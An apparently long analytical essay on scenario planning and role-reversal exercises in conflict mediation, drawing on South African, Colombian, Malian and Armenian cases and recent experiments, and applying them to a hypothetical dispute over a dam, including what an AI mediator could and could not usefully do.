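Kahane was running a scenario team at the oil company Shell when a group of South Africans invited him to facilitate the first of these projects. Nelson Mandela was out of prison, and his party, the African National Congress (ANC), was negotiating with the white government over the end of apartheid. According to Reos Partners' *Mont Fleur Scenarios* (2005), 22 prominent politicians, activists, academics and businessmen met at a conference centre outside Cape Town for three workshops of three days each. (Kahane mentions a fourth workshop.) They agreed on four stories about the years 1992 to 2002:

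- *Ostrich*: the white government avoids a real settlement with the black majority, and the crisis goes on.
- *Lame Duck*: the sides reach a settlement, but it leaves the new government too weak to satisfy anybody.
- *Icarus*: a popular new government spends more than the country can afford, and the economy crashes.
- *Flight of the Flamingos*: the transition succeeds, and everyone in the society rises slowly, together.

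The team published the stories as a newspaper insert, made a 30-minute video and presented them to more than fifty groups, including political parties, companies and trade unions.

*Icarus* got the most attention. Most ANC leaders assumed that they could simply redistribute money from rich whites to poor blacks. The party's two top economists, Trevor Manuel and Tito Mboweni, presented the scenarios to them. When some of the leaders objected, Joe Slovo, who chaired the South African Communist Party, argued for taking *Icarus* seriously because he had seen socialist programmes fail elsewhere. Once in power, the ANC controlled spending strictly. Kahane credits Mont Fleur with helping to change the party's thinking and avert an economic disaster. Manuel, who became finance minister, was more cautious, saying that Mont Fleur did not lead directly to the government's 1996 economic policy, although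 a fair amount of the policy went back to it.

Another of Kahane's anecdotes shows how hard it is to trace the influence. Derek Keys, the white government's finance minister, attended a workshop and one evening offered to share an economic briefing he had given the cabinet. Manuel repeated it to Mandela, who decided to break the deadlock in the negotiations and later recalled that the briefing had frightened him. The briefing may have been the most important thing that happened at Mont Fleur, but it was about the present, and any other workshop could also have brought Keys and Manuel together.

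*Icarus* also shows that a scenario can be used to argue against a policy, in this case the one most ANC leaders favoured. Business leaders found it reassuring, and the ANC found it hard to dismiss because the left's own economists had helped to write it. The party could easily have ignored the same story if a consultant or a computer had produced it.

### Destino Colombia

In 1995 a Colombian businessman, Manuel José Carvajal, read about Mont Fleur and wanted to try the method in his own country, where the army, left-wing guerrillas, right-wing paramilitaries and drug traffickers had been fighting for decades. Kahane tells the story in The Systems Thinker's *New Stories Can Generate New Realities*. Carvajal joined forces with Juan Manuel Santos, a journalist turned politician, and they invited leaders from all sides to a meeting. A Communist councillor asked Santos whether he was really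 supposed to sit down with a paramilitary leader who had tried to have him killed five times. Santos replied that he was inviting him precisely to prevent a sixth attempt. A guerrilla asked by telephone whether his side would have to agree to a ceasefire first. Kahane said no, because this was not a negotiation, and the only condition was a willingness to talk and listen. (The tribe could still reasonably ask for some acknowledgement of the broken treaty before it joined such a project.)

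Santos then stepped back because he was too partisan, and a more neutral committee chose the team. The team included guerrillas, paramilitaries, military officers, peasants, trade unionists and businesspeople. The committee left out drug traffickers. It also left out everyone in President Ernesto Samper's administration, because many people suspected that traffickers had helped finance his campaign. Carvajal later considered excluding the administration a mistake, since the government ignored the team's work until Samper's term ended.

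In 1997 the team met three times over four months, for ten days in total, at a farm outside Medellín. Two guerrilla groups took part by telephone, with three men calling from prison and one from exile in Costa Rica. At first some participants were afraid even to walk near the speakerphones. The guerrillas promised not to kill anyone for what they said in the meetings, and after a while people gathered around the phones during breaks to keep talking. A landowner told the group that he didn't trust the guerrillas at all and that the best hope for peace was to fight them harder. His view became the third of the team's four stories:

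- *When the Sun Rises We'll See*: nobody tackles the country's problems, and it falls into chaos.
- *A Bird in the Hand Is Worth Two in the Bush*: the government and the guerrillas negotiate a compromise.
- *Forward March!*: a frustrated public supports a government that crushes the guerrillas by force.
- *In Unity Lies Strength*: Colombians change from the bottom up, towards respect and cooperation.

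A team that included guerrillas agreed on a set of stories in which the army might defeat the guerrillas, an outcome they would never have accepted as a proposal.

The workshop may have helped to save the life of one of its members, Jaime Caicedo, the head of the Communist Party. Iván Duque, a paramilitary commander (not the later president of the same name), spent an evening there drinking and playing the guitar with Caicedo and a retired general. Many years later, Kahane heard that Duque had talked his boss out of having Caicedo assassinated by arguing that he and Caicedo had been on the same team.

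The effect on the country is much harder to see. Angelika Rettberg, a political scientist, concluded in 2006 that the project had mostly changed its participants, with less apparent impact on their professional lives and on public policy. But in 2007 Antanas Mockus, a former mayor of Bogotá, told Kahane that Colombia had been working through the stories in order, with failed negotiations after 1998 and a military campaign after 2002. Mockus suspected that some businesspeople and landowners had picked *Forward March!* as the best option and proposed it to the new government as a plan. This is only a hypothesis, but it should worry a mediator, because a group's description of a possible war may have helped somebody promote one.

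In 2012 Santos, by then president, called the scenarios prophetic and said that his government was bringing about the fourth. His praise is weak evidence that they predicted events, because a government facing an insurgency can ignore it, negotiate, fight or try to unite the country, so almost any outcome would have matched one of the scenarios. In 2016 his government signed a peace agreement with the FARC, the larger of the two guerrilla groups. That looks more like the second scenario than the fourth, though in 2012 he had said the second had already failed.

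### What the two cases can show

We can be confident that enemies in both countries met, finished the work and published it. Participants' reports that they came to see each other differently are also believable, although the organizers chose whom to quote. The claims about national history are harder to support. To show that Mont Fleur changed the ANC's economic policy, we would need to know what the ANC would have done without it, and we have no way to observe that. Reos Partners points out that South Africans set up dozens of forums in the same years, on subjects from housing to the constitution, and that the personal connections made at Mont Fleur were typical of the period. Any of these forums, or the collapse of the Soviet Union, could have pushed the party in the same direction.

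The Colombian project has the same problem. Neither project had a comparison group of similar people who did not take part, and the organizers picked people for their influence and willingness to talk, some of whom might have softened their positions anyway. In The Systems Thinker, Kahane writes that after 20 years of such work he doesn't really know whether the projects succeeded or failed.

### A follow-up in Mali

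The most systematic evidence comes from *Can scenario planning catalyse transformational change?*, in which Totin, Butler and colleagues followed up a two-day workshop held in August 2015 in Koutiala, a farming district in Mali. The 38 participants included farmers, village leaders, officials and journalists. They listed the forces that could change farming and food supplies by 2030 and ranked each by how uncertain and how influential it was. Then four groups wrote scenarios based on the forces that ranked highest on both. A year later, the researchers interviewed 26 participants.

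| Change since the workshop | People reporting it, out of 26 |
|---|---|
| New or closer relationships | 24 |
| Learning from people in other groups | 17 |
| Changes in their own daily practice | 16 |
| A better grasp of how the issues connect | 4 |

The researchers found no change in policy. People took up new practices, including planting trees and recycling household waste, but other projects in the district were already promoting recycling, so the workshop may not have been the cause. The study again had no comparison group. The researchers also ran the workshop themselves, which gave participants a reason to be polite about it.

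Koutiala's participants were not opponents, and their question was what farming *should* look like in 2030, a wording that Bojer and Winter would advise against in a dispute. But a village chairperson and an agricultural adviser who had been on bad terms over a piece of land peacefully resolved their small dispute after two days of working together.

The results resemble those Rettberg found in Colombia, where individuals and relationships changed but institutions showed little sign of change. Totin and colleagues partly blame the absence of anyone from the national government. They also cite research in Indonesia which concluded that getting climate change into development plans takes five to ten years and much more than scenarios. If the valley tries this method, the team should include somebody with real influence over what the dam's owner does.

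### What peacebuilders do now

CMI, a Finnish peace organization founded by former president Martti Ahtisaari, has developed a digital version of the method and used it in Yemen, Libya, Palestine and Armenia. According to CMI (2023), participants first analyse the present. They enter their views on an online platform, anonymously if they like, and the platform plots the answers so that everyone can see where people differ. They write scenarios only after this step, and then turn them into a plan. In Yemen, participants mapped the causes of the conflict and the links between them before turning to the future. CMI reports that this reduced misunderstandings and gave people a sense of ownership, but offers no measurements.

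CMI hopes that participants will agree on a future they all want, so its product is partly a vision. This is harder for the two sides than Kahane's third step. The farmers and the tribe might well write four stories together about what could happen and still fail to agree on one they would both like.

Peace Dialogue's *Multi-Stakeholder Foresight Dialogue* (2025) summarizes a recent example that CMI also facilitated. On 31 May and 1 June 2025, Armenian parliamentarians, officials and civil society groups met in Dilijan and wrote four scenarios about relations with Azerbaijan. These included a new government pursuing peace under growing Russian influence, a collapse of the peace talks, and a full peace agreement followed by closer ties with the European Union and the United States. The scenarios depended largely on Armenian politics, including the elections due in 2026, and Peace Dialogue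 mentions no Azerbaijani participants. So this was probably one side thinking about its future with the other, which is useful preparation for a dialogue but doesn't test whether opponents can write scenarios together.

Emigration, social polarization and pressure from foreign powers came up in nearly every story, whether the peace talks succeeded or failed. A mediator can use this, because people don't have to agree on which scenario to hope for before they start working on a problem that appears in all of them.

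The organizers don't claim to have proved that any of this resolves conflicts. McCartney and colleagues admit that futures methods need more proof and point out that the field has no agreed terminology, which makes it hard even to compare projects.

### Four stories about the dam

Suppose a team of farmers, tribal members, a government official and a few people who live below the dam rank their drivers as the participants in Mali did. The top two are how much water the river carries in summer and whether the government pays for what it has promised. Each could go one of two ways by 2056, which gives four combinations, and the team writes a story for each.

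| | The government pays | The government doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| The river stays full | *The Long Pipe*: The government removes the dam in 2036 and builds pumps for the orchards. The fish slowly return. Electricity bills put the smallest farms out of business. | *One More Patch*: Nobody can afford to repair the dam properly or remove it, so engineers patch it after every flood. The orchards survive, the fish stay away, and the tribe spends 20 years in court. |
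| The river shrinks | *Cold Water*: Summers get so hot that the fish need cold water from the bottom of the reservoir. The dam stays, with a channel around it, and the tribe helps to run it. The government pays farmers to leave half their land dry. | *Last One Out*: There is too little water for the orchards or the fish. Each side blames the other, and most young people leave the valley. |

These stories make it harder for people to stick to their slogans. In *The Long Pipe*, the tribe gets the dam removal it wanted but has to think about the families who lose their farms. In *Cold Water*, the tribe is the side that wants to keep the dam. Bojer and Winter report something similar in Brazil, where rival camps wrote the risks and costs of their own favourite policies into the scenarios.

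It helps to choose drivers that neither side controls. The fate of the dam is deliberately not one of them. If it were, the farmers would get their way in two stories and the tribe in the other two, and the team would be back to debating whether the dam should come out.

Even so, the choice of drivers can be unfair. If the team had picked electricity prices and fruit prices, all four stories could have been plausible without mentioning the treaty. The choice of 2056 also matters, because some time horizons favor one side.

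The team can now check proposals against the stories, an exercise that Enbaye calls wind tunnelling. A promise to remove the dam in 2036 whatever happens would suit the fish in *The Long Pipe* and harm them in *Cold Water*. A promise to keep it forever would tie the valley to endless patching in *One More Patch*. By contrast, a rule for sharing water in a dry summer costs little to write and would be useful in all four, even if the valley rarely needed it while the river stayed full. That is a modest result, but the two sides could sign it while they still disagreed about the dam. (A participant could also speak as somebody living in one of the four valleys, which would add role reversal to the exercise.)

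### Language models in scenario workshops

Researchers have begun to test language models in workshops about the future, but apparently not yet with people in a dispute. The closest test, described by Persson, Amann and colleagues in *Co-Creating the Future with AI*, involved ten managers of a municipal energy and waste company in the Swedish city of Borås. The managers split into two groups, and each group chose one outcome for each of seven themes, such as energy prices and who handles the waste. Each theme had two or three possible outcomes, which makes 288 combinations. The facilitators typed each group's choices into ChatGPT, which drafted a scenario set in 2045. The managers then discussed the drafts and helped to revise them.

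Six of the ten answered a survey afterwards. They tended to agree that creating the scenarios gave them a sense of ownership and that ChatGPT had added something, though they found the method a little confusing. Because there were only six responses and no comparison group working without AI, this shows only that the procedure is workable. The model was GPT-3.5, which is now very old.

Two larger studies used the Futures Wheel, an exercise in which people start from a change, ask what would happen next, and then ask the same about each answer. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, ran ten workshops with 54 people, some with AI help and some without. The groups used the wheel or other brainstorming methods to think through the effects of new AI products. AI help improved the quality of the results for a chatbot companion,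 a familiar kind of product, but barely changed it for a system that allocates donated kidneys. People used the AI more when sorting ideas and deciding what to do than when coming up with ideas. They preferred asking for help to having the AI interrupt.

Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, had AI agents go through the wheel 30 times for each of four products and compared the results with those of 42 experts and 42 laypeople. The agents produced 86 to 110 consequences per product, which the researchers condensed into 27 to 47 distinct risks, many with effects across society. The experts named fewer and usually narrower risks, but other experts rated those as more likely. The laypeople raised more emotionally charged concerns.

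The valley case is probably more like the kidney system than the chatbot, because so much depends on what local people know about the river and each other. So an AI mediator should let the team run out of ideas before suggesting consequences that nobody has mentioned.

### Dividing the work

An AI mediator could do much of the supporting work for the stories. It could collect ideas from hundreds of residents who can't spare 15 days, and show the team what the ideas have in common and which are unusual. CMI (2025) reports using AI tools in Yemen to analyse local views and reach marginalized communities. An AI mediator could also translate, which in Mali required interpreters working between French and Bambara. It could turn a day's notes into four drafts by the next morning and check them for contradictions, such as a farmer who sells the orchard in 2035 and harvests it in 2040, or a reservoir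 that is full during a drought.

The parties should choose the drivers, since these determine what the stories can be about. They should also name the stories and decide which are plausible. Names can affect how people react to the stories. South African president F.W. de Klerk responded to the Mont Fleur scenarios, one of which was called Ostrich, by saying, "I am not an Ostrich." If an AI mediator gave that name to a story in which the valley keeps its dam, the farmers would be right to call the mediator biased.

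Handing too much to the AI would also take away time in which the two sides could improve their relationship. In Mali, nearly everyone reported better relationships, and in Colombia the best evidence of change concerns two men who spent an evening together. If a language model wrote all four stories in a minute, the farmers and the tribe would lose the hours they would have spent working together. It makes sense for the AI to do the typing, but the two sides still need to argue about whether the pumps would work.

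### How AI-written scenarios go wrong

In the drafts from Borås, ChatGPT added judgments that the choices in the prompts didn't imply, and these are easy to miss. One group chose a future in which the public sector handles most of the waste, and ChatGPT added that this made the system more efficient and sustainable. The other group chose private companies, and ChatGPT added that this led to "a lack of coordination and efficiency". Persson and colleagues also report that ChatGPT presented some trends as good that participants had seen as bad. This led to a useful discussion among colleagues, but in the valley, a draft saying that the tribe's role in running the dam causes delays could end the exercise.

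Newer models write much better, but good writing may make such additions harder to spot. In *Investigating the Perception of the Future in GPT-3, -3.5 and GPT-4* (2026), experts could not tell machine-written scenarios from human ones. They rated GPT-3.5's scenarios as more human-like than those written by people, although many of GPT-3.5's were incomplete. So a mediator can't count on even expert readers to notice that a story has no local knowledge behind it.

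Language models also tend to repeat themselves. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) compared human and machine-written stories based on the same prompts and found that the machine-written ones resembled each other far more, especially when they came from the same model. *Echoes in AI* (2025) found the same plot elements recurring in models' stories, while people often wrote things that the models rarely or never came up with. Both studies looked at fiction, but there is a clear risk that four drafts about the valley would tell the same story with different details and miss the surprising future that makes the exercise worthwhile.

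Participants may also reject scenarios that somebody else wrote, including an AI's drafts. Simpson concluded from the Hong Kong workshop, which used ready-made scenarios, that people would do better to develop their own if they had time.

A mediator can reduce these risks by having mixed pairs of farmers and tribal members sketch each story in a few sentences before the AI writes anything. The AI then expands the sketches and marks every claim it added, and either side can strike out any of them. If the AI adds a claim that shared control of the dam causes delays, the delegate can ask why, and the team can decide whether the delays belong in the story.

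## Asking each side to speak for the other

A farmer who helps to write *The Long Pipe* has to imagine the valley without its dam, but still does so as a farmer. In role reversal, the farmer describes the dam as the tribe sees it. Role reversal takes three forms: restating the other side's view until they accept the summary, arguing their case, and speaking as somebody who isn't in the room. These are so different that evidence about one barely applies to the others. Researchers have studied the second form most, with mixed results.

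### Restating until the other side agrees

The psychologist Carl Rogers described the restating rule in a talk at Northwestern University in 1951, which The Marginalian's *How to Fix Breakdowns in Communication* (2025) recounts. As the Center for Building a Culture of Empathy quotes it, people in an argument may speak for themselves only after restating the previous speaker's ideas and feelings "accurately, and to that speaker's satisfaction". An AI mediator can run it in five steps:

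1. One person explains their view for a few minutes without interruption.
2. The other person restates it and doesn't reply to it yet.
3. The mediator asks the first person what is wrong or missing.
4. The second person tries again, until the first is satisfied.
5. They swap.

The second step is harder than it looks. *Reflective Listening* (Katz and McNulty, 1994) tells listeners to attend to both the content and the feeling of what somebody says, and to set aside their own perspective.

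In the valley, the delegate might begin, "The treaty promised us the fish. The government built the dam anyway, and my grandmother never caught another salmon here." The farmer tries, "You want the dam out because you miss the salmon." The mediator asks the delegate if that's right. "No," she says. "I'd be angry even if the salmon had come back by themselves. They gave us their word." The farmer tries again, "The government made you a promise and broke it when that was convenient. You want the fish, but you also want somebody to keep the promise." She says yes. Then the farmer explains that the bank lent him money against the orchard, and that without water the orchard is worth nothing. "You're worried about money," says the delegate. He answers that he's worried about being the one who loses the land his father planted, and she tries again.

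The corrections are the most useful part of this conversation. The farmer's first version was polite, but if he had acted on it, he might have offered to pay for a fish hatchery, which would have given the tribe salmon without keeping the promise. Nobody had to pretend to hold a view they reject, so this is the least risky of the three exercises. One side can still stall the talks by rejecting every summary. After about three failed attempts, the mediator can ask the speaker to write the summary and the listener to read it back.

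### Arguing the other side's case

Restating stops at an accurate summary. In the second exercise, a person has to make the case as if they believed it, which means finding reasons and answering objections. A mediator could set it up like this:

1. Both sides agree to take part, and agree that nothing anyone says in the exercise counts as a concession.
2. Each person spends some time preparing, and may ask the other side for facts.
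3. The farmer argues for removing the dam, and the delegate argues for keeping it.
4. Each side corrects the case the other made for it.
5. Everyone returns to their own role and says what they still disagree with.

Psychologists first tested the idea in the 1960s by having people who disagreed argue for each other's point of view. Deutsch (1966), in *Techniques of Inducing Cooperation Between Adversaries*, describes an experiment that David Johnson ran under his supervision to find out when this role reversal reduces conflict. Johnson published it in 1967, and Muney and Deutsch (1968) reported a second experiment in *The effects of role-reversal during the discussion of opposing viewpoints*. Gillespie and Richardson (2011), in *Exchanging social positions*, call the findings contradictory on whether role reversal brings people's views closer together.

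The usual way to reconcile such findings is to say that the effect depends on what people discover. *商务谈判英语:Role Reversal*, a 听力课堂 lesson for Chinese learners of business English, summarizes the classic studies as showing that role reversal can help people understand each other and bring their positions closer if the positions were compatible to begin with, but may make the differences look sharper if the positions are fundamentally incompatible.

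Suppose the farmers think the tribe wants the reservoir drained all year, but the tribe only needs the fish to get past the dam during their run, when the orchards need little water. A farmer who prepares the tribe's case will find this out, which will settle most of the quarrel over water. But suppose the fish run in July, when the orchards need the most water, and there isn't enough for both. A farmer who argues the tribe's case well will learn that the tribe can't give way, and the tribe's delegate will learn the same about the farmers. They'll understand each other better but be further from a deal than when each thought the other was bluffing.

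That isn't always a bad result, since an agreement that rests on a misunderstanding may not last. But a mediator would like to know before it starts whether there is a misunderstanding to clear up, and the parties are poor judges of this. *They saw a negotiation* reports an experiment in which observers who favoured neither side were more likely than the negotiators to notice where the two sides' interests were compatible. An AI mediator that has privately asked both sides what they need, and in which months, may be able to tell. If there is no misunderstanding, it can skip the exercise and look for a trade between water and something else.

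### Pretending well enough to fool a judge

Gamba and colleagues ran the most detailed recent test of arguing the other side's case. They turned the exercise into a game called the Ideological Turing Test, after Alan Turing's test of whether a judge can tell a computer from a person. In the game, judges try to tell people who believe what they are saying from people who are pretending.

The 203 participants were students at a large American university, with firm views on issues such as abortion law. Some prepared for 25 minutes and then debated a partner for another 25 by anonymous text chat. Others also prepared for 25 minutes but wrote an essay. In each format, participants were randomly assigned to argue for their own side or the opposite one. Other participants then judged who had the better argument and who was pretending, and people earned the main bonus only if they did well at both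 arguing and seeming sincere. This gave the pretenders a reason to find arguments a real opponent might use, rather than write an easily spotted parody.

The table shows what share of the people who argued for the opposite side moved in the hoped-for direction. "Warmer" means they rated the group they liked least on the issue more warmly than before, and "closer" means their own position shifted towards the other side or the middle.

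| | Warmer, straight afterwards | Warmer, about two weeks later | Closer, straight afterwards | Closer, about two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote for the other side | 60% | 38% | 68% | 46% |
| Debated from the other side | About 45% | About 50% | About 45% | 48% |

Writing reduced animosity more at first, but about two weeks later the researchers could no longer distinguish the reduction from zero. The debaters' animosity fell less initially, but the drop was still detectable at that point. Shifts in position lasted in both groups. Gamba and colleagues think the change in feeling lasts after a debate because defending the other side's view against live objections makes people process it more deeply.

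This explanation is attractive, but the data behind it are thin. Only 13 of the people who wrote for the other side answered the follow-up, so the 38% in the table is five people. The researchers randomly assigned which side each person argued, but not whether they wrote or debated. The debates took place in the 2023–24 academic year and the writing sessions in the autumn of 2024, shortly after a presidential election, so the election could account for some of the difference. Checking that the two sets of students were similar at the start helps, but it can't remove the effect of the news. When the researchers compared all four groups, they found no clear difference in how much animosity fell, even between people who debated for the opposite side and people who debated for their own.

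The researchers also paired debaters who already agreed with each other, then had one of them pretend to disagree. So a student who opposed abortion and argued for abortion rights was debating somebody who also opposed abortion. This matters a lot for mediation because the farmer and the delegate would each have to speak for an opponent while a real opponent listened, which nobody in the study had to do.

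Students whom the judges found convincing didn't change more than students who fooled no one, so an AI mediator has no reason to score people's performances. The exercise also isn't much fun, and only 16% to 33% of each group said they would probably or definitely do it again without pay.

### Arguing with a chatbot

If the farmers and the tribe aren't ready to face each other, each could practise against a chatbot. *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 527 American Republicans and Democrats. Most argued with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, typically for about 16 minutes, about a contested policy such as whether everybody should be able to vote by mail. Some argued for what they believed and others for the opposite, and the chatbot always argued against them. A comparison group of 58 wrote essays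 alone.

Straight after the conversation, people who had argued for their own side showed a larger drop in affective polarization (*d* = 0.21) and moved further towards the other side's position (*d* = 0.20) than people who had argued against their own view. Both effects are small. The researchers had expected people to benefit more from arguing against their own view.

The chatbot's replies may explain this. When people who favour voting by mail argue for it, the chatbot responds with well-made objections, but when they argue against it, the chatbot gives them well-made reasons to go on believing what they already believe. Zhu and colleagues suspect that this eloquent support discouraged people from reconsidering. Their essay writers give some support to this idea. People who wrote an essay for the opposite side reported understanding the other side's perspective better than people who argued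 for that side against the chatbot (*d* = 0.53), so the chatbot seems to have hindered understanding.

In half of the conversations the chatbot tried to win, and in the other half it looked for common ground and said things like "Help me see what I'm missing". The collaborative version reduced affective polarization more among people who argued against their own view (*d* = 0.26), but the two versions did not differ significantly among people who argued for their own view.

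Arguing against one's own view may have had a delayed benefit. In the two weeks after the first session, people who had done it became more inclined in general to consider other people's perspectives. Zhu and colleagues compare this to a "sleeper effect", in which people forget what made them resist an argument before they forget the argument itself. But the change was small, they hadn't planned this analysis, and about a third of the participants did not come back for the second session, so the result justifies another experiment but not much more for now.

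Also, 17.3% of the people asked to argue against their own view didn't do so, according to a language model that classified the conversations. Including them in the analysis probably made the exercise look somewhat less effective than it is for people who do it. But the resulting estimate is still the right one for a mediator, who can't make people cooperate either.

### Why the two experiments disagree

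The two experiments conflict less about feelings than they seem to, because the student study was too small to detect a difference of *d* = 0.2 in either direction between debating from one's own side and debating from the opposite one. They do conflict about positions. Immediately afterwards, students who debated from the opposite side had shifted more than those who debated from their own, whereas among people who argued with a chatbot, those who argued from their own side had shifted more.

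| | Gamba and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Partner | A fellow student | GPT-5.1 |
| Preparation | 25 minutes | The chatbot opened the argument at once |
| Reward for doing it well | Up to $24 or course credit, for arguing well and seeming sincere | £1 for some people |
| Participants | Students willing to discuss the issue | Republicans and Democrats recruited online |
| Measure of feeling | Warmth towards the less-liked group on the issue | Gap between ratings of people who agree and people who disagree |
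| Second measurement | The same issue, about two weeks later | A new issue, two weeks later |

The most important difference between the experiments is probably the partner. In both, people who argued against their own view faced a partner who defended their real view. But a student typing in a chat window is a much weaker advocate than GPT-5.1, and the students had spent 25 minutes building the other side's case before they heard any reply. They also had good reason to argue seriously, because a half-hearted argument would reveal their real view. A £1 bonus made no difference to polarization in the chatbot experiment, though it's hard to know whether $24 would have.

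Neither experiment can settle how long the effects last. In their second session, Zhu and colleagues measured participants' feelings towards people on each side of a new issue, so they couldn't tell whether anyone still felt warmer towards opponents on the first issue. Gamba and colleagues did ask about the same issue again, but they asked few people.

These explanations are guesses, since nobody has varied the partner, the preparation and the reward in one experiment. Still, writing alone for the other side went fairly well in both experiments, at least at first, and hearing an expert defence of one's own opinion did not help. So if an AI mediator asks a farmer to argue for removing the dam, it shouldn't respond with the best case for keeping it. It could let the farmer write the argument alone, ask a question or two about weak points, and then, if the farmer agrees, show it to the delegate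 for correction.

### Changing places

People can also take the other side's place without arguing. Gillespie and Richardson object that the experiments of the 1960s had people think and talk as the other side but never put them in the other side's situation. They tested an actual swap in a puzzle for two. A "director" had a map with a route on it and had to describe the route to a "follower", who had the same map without the route. After three ordinary rounds, the researchers secretly gave the director a map with an extra road, so that the follower could not draw the route. To succeed, the pair had to work out that their maps were different.

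None of the 22 pairs who had kept the same jobs throughout managed it, but 12 of the 22 pairs who had swapped jobs for one earlier round did. In a second experiment with 120 people, swapping also worked better than having people imagine the other person's perspective. Perhaps a director who has been a follower is slower to blame the follower for getting lost, or listens more when the follower says something is wrong.

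The people in these pairs shared a goal and had no quarrel, so the result may not carry over to a dispute. Still, the farmers and the tribe have something like two different maps. A farmer could spend a day counting fish below the dam with the tribe's biologist, and the delegate could spend a day working out which orchard rows get water in a dry week. An AI mediator can't provide these experiences, but it can suggest them and ask each person afterwards what surprised them.

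Expecting to switch roles may also help. Bagchi, Koukova and colleagues found in *Walking in my shoes* that, in repeated price negotiations, people who expected buyer and seller to switch roles next time made more concessions and agreed faster. The valley could apply this by having the two sides take turns setting the summer water schedule.

### Speaking as someone who isn't there

In the third exercise, people speak for somebody who can't attend, such as a child who will live in the valley in 2056. Psychodrama, a form of therapy in which people act out their problems, has long done something similar. Kellermann, in *Role reversal in psychodrama*, separates reversals between two people who are both present from those in which a stand-in represents somebody absent. When both people are present, each can correct the other's performance, and he recommends this form for resolving conflicts. An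 absent person can't correct anything, so the performance mainly reveals how the performer sees them. A mediator therefore needs some extra steps:

1. The parties agree on who is missing and why that person matters.
2. The mediator gathers what anyone actually knows about the person's situation, and separates this from guesses.
3. A participant speaks as that person, in the first person, for a few minutes.
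4. The others ask questions, and the participant answers in the role.
5. The participant leaves the role, and everyone discusses which of the answers they have any evidence for.
6. If the person exists and is reachable, somebody asks them.

Researchers in Japan have developed a method called Future Design, in which people speak for those who haven't been born. In a laboratory game that Kamijo, Saijo and colleagues published in 2017, small groups chose between a larger payment that reduced what later groups could earn and a smaller one that did not. When no one represented the later groups, 28% chose the smaller payment, compared with 60% when one member had that job. The Japanese town of Yahaba has since used the idea in its planning. Some residents drew up plans as themselves and others as people living in 2060, and then the two groups negotiated.

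That is a large effect for such a simple change, and it's the best reason to think that a voice from the future can alter a decision. But the valley is harder than the game, because everybody in the game knew that the later groups wanted more money, while nobody knows what a resident of 2056 will want from the dam. A farmer playing that resident will probably describe being grateful for the orchards, and the delegate will probably describe fishing. The two sides would then be continuing their present argument in the name of people who can't object. A fairer version would have two future residents, a member of the tribe with treaty rights and somebody who has inherited a farm, and each side would play the other side's resident. Each would then have to work out what the other side's grandchildren stand to lose.

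The future resident also shouldn't outrank people who are alive now. The delegate, for example, speaks for people who have a treaty but no fish today. "Think of the children of 2056" is hard to argue with, and either side can use it to make a present claim seem selfish.

### When a language model plays the part

People are often bad at playing somebody they know little about. Fulay and Roy saw participants at a student assembly struggle to play the characters the organizers had given them, so the two researchers had a language model play the characters instead. *The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) describes a trial of the tool at a three-day assembly on making a university campus greener. The 19 participants were students already keen on the subject, and the group included no staff, local shopkeepers or sceptics.

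The tool transcribed half an hour of a small group's discussion. It then invented three people whom the group's decisions might affect, giving each a short life story and details such as job, income and politics. The students chose one to hear from. The model wrote what that person would disagree with and what the group had overlooked, and it could also write a question for the assembly's panel of experts. One invented business owner complained that the students had talked a lot about activism and hardly about cost.

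The students agreed strongly that the tool had started discussions about missing perspectives, and some groups went on to ask the panel how the university's policies would affect small businesses. They were less impressed by the model's questions, which some found too general. After the first day, students reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them about sustainability. But they had spent the day in other discussions too, and Fulay and Roy don't attribute the change to the tool.

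One student worried that the tool could "stifle diverse voices" by becoming a poor substitute for inviting them, and suggested that it simply list the missing points without inventing people. Other students liked the life stories because they made the problems feel real. For a dispute, the sceptical student has the better argument. Fulay and Roy point out that language models predict the opinions of minorities less accurately and can caricature them. In the valley, an invented tribal elder with a moving life story could say something that no member of the tribe believes, and the farmers might remember the elder better than the delegate.

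So an AI mediator should never speak as the tribe or the farmers when they are available to speak for themselves. It can ask whether anyone has considered the people who live below the dam, the fruit pickers who come each summer or the town that buys the dam's electricity, and list what might worry them. Someone should then call a few of them. The only people nobody can call are those who don't exist yet, and the mediator should label every opinion it gives them as invented.

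### Who plays whom, and in front of whom

A mediator has to choose roles carefully. Kellermann describes a therapist who chose not to ask a sexually abused woman to play any of her abusers, because victims can get lost in trying to understand and forgive. A broken treaty is a different kind of injury, but the same caution applies. The mediator can reasonably ask the delegate to speak as a farmer with a mortgage, but it shouldn't ask her to justify the government's decision to break its word.

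People also find it harder to play somebody whose life is very unlike their own, as Kellermann notes, and this creates a dilemma about which arguments to ask for. According to the Institute for Public Relations, people who try to adopt an opponent's perspective before writing the opponent's arguments may change their minds less, because they come up with arguments that appeal to values they don't share. The exception is an opponent with similar values. A farmer might therefore be more moved by "a contract is a contract" than by what the river means to the tribe. But if the tribe cares most about what the river means, the more persuasive version is also the less accurate one. A mediator whose job is to help the sides understand each other should choose accuracy, even if fewer people change their minds. (Role-play can certainly change minds, as an experiment in which it raised support for refugees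 shows.)

As for tone, the chatbot experiment favours a partner who asks for help in understanding over one who tries to win. An AI mediator has a further reason to avoid debating. If it argues for removing the dam so that the farmers can practise, they may not believe later that it is impartial.

Whether people should speak in private or in front of the other side depends on the exercise. A first attempt at the other side's case will probably be clumsy, and the lesson from 听力课堂 recommends using role reversal while preparing for a negotiation, or in a private meeting of one team when the talks are going badly. But privacy may make people less willing to try. In *Performance evaluation as a determinant of willingness to defend a counterattitudinal position*, students were more willing to compromise their own position for an advantage in a debate when they expected the experimenter or their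 teammates to evaluate them than when the debate was private. A farmer who praises the treaty in front of other farmers may suffer for it later, so the mediator should let each person choose.

Speaking directly to the other side, unlike practice, lets people tell their opponents that they have influenced an offer. In *Acknowledging the Other Side in Negotiation*, Ward, Disston and colleagues (2008) had 39 students who supported legalizing marijuana negotiate with an actor who pretended to oppose it. The actor always offered a compromise that the student had earlier rated as somewhat attractive. She told some students that she had changed her proposal because of what they had said, and told the rest that she had decided on it beforehand. Students who heard that they had influenced her saw the offer as a bigger concession (4.05 on a seven-point scale, against 3.45) and were more likely to accept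 it, although they didn't find it more attractive. The sample was small, and the actor was lying. But a farmer who has truly changed an offer after restating the delegate's view should tell her so, because she may otherwise assume that he had already planned it.

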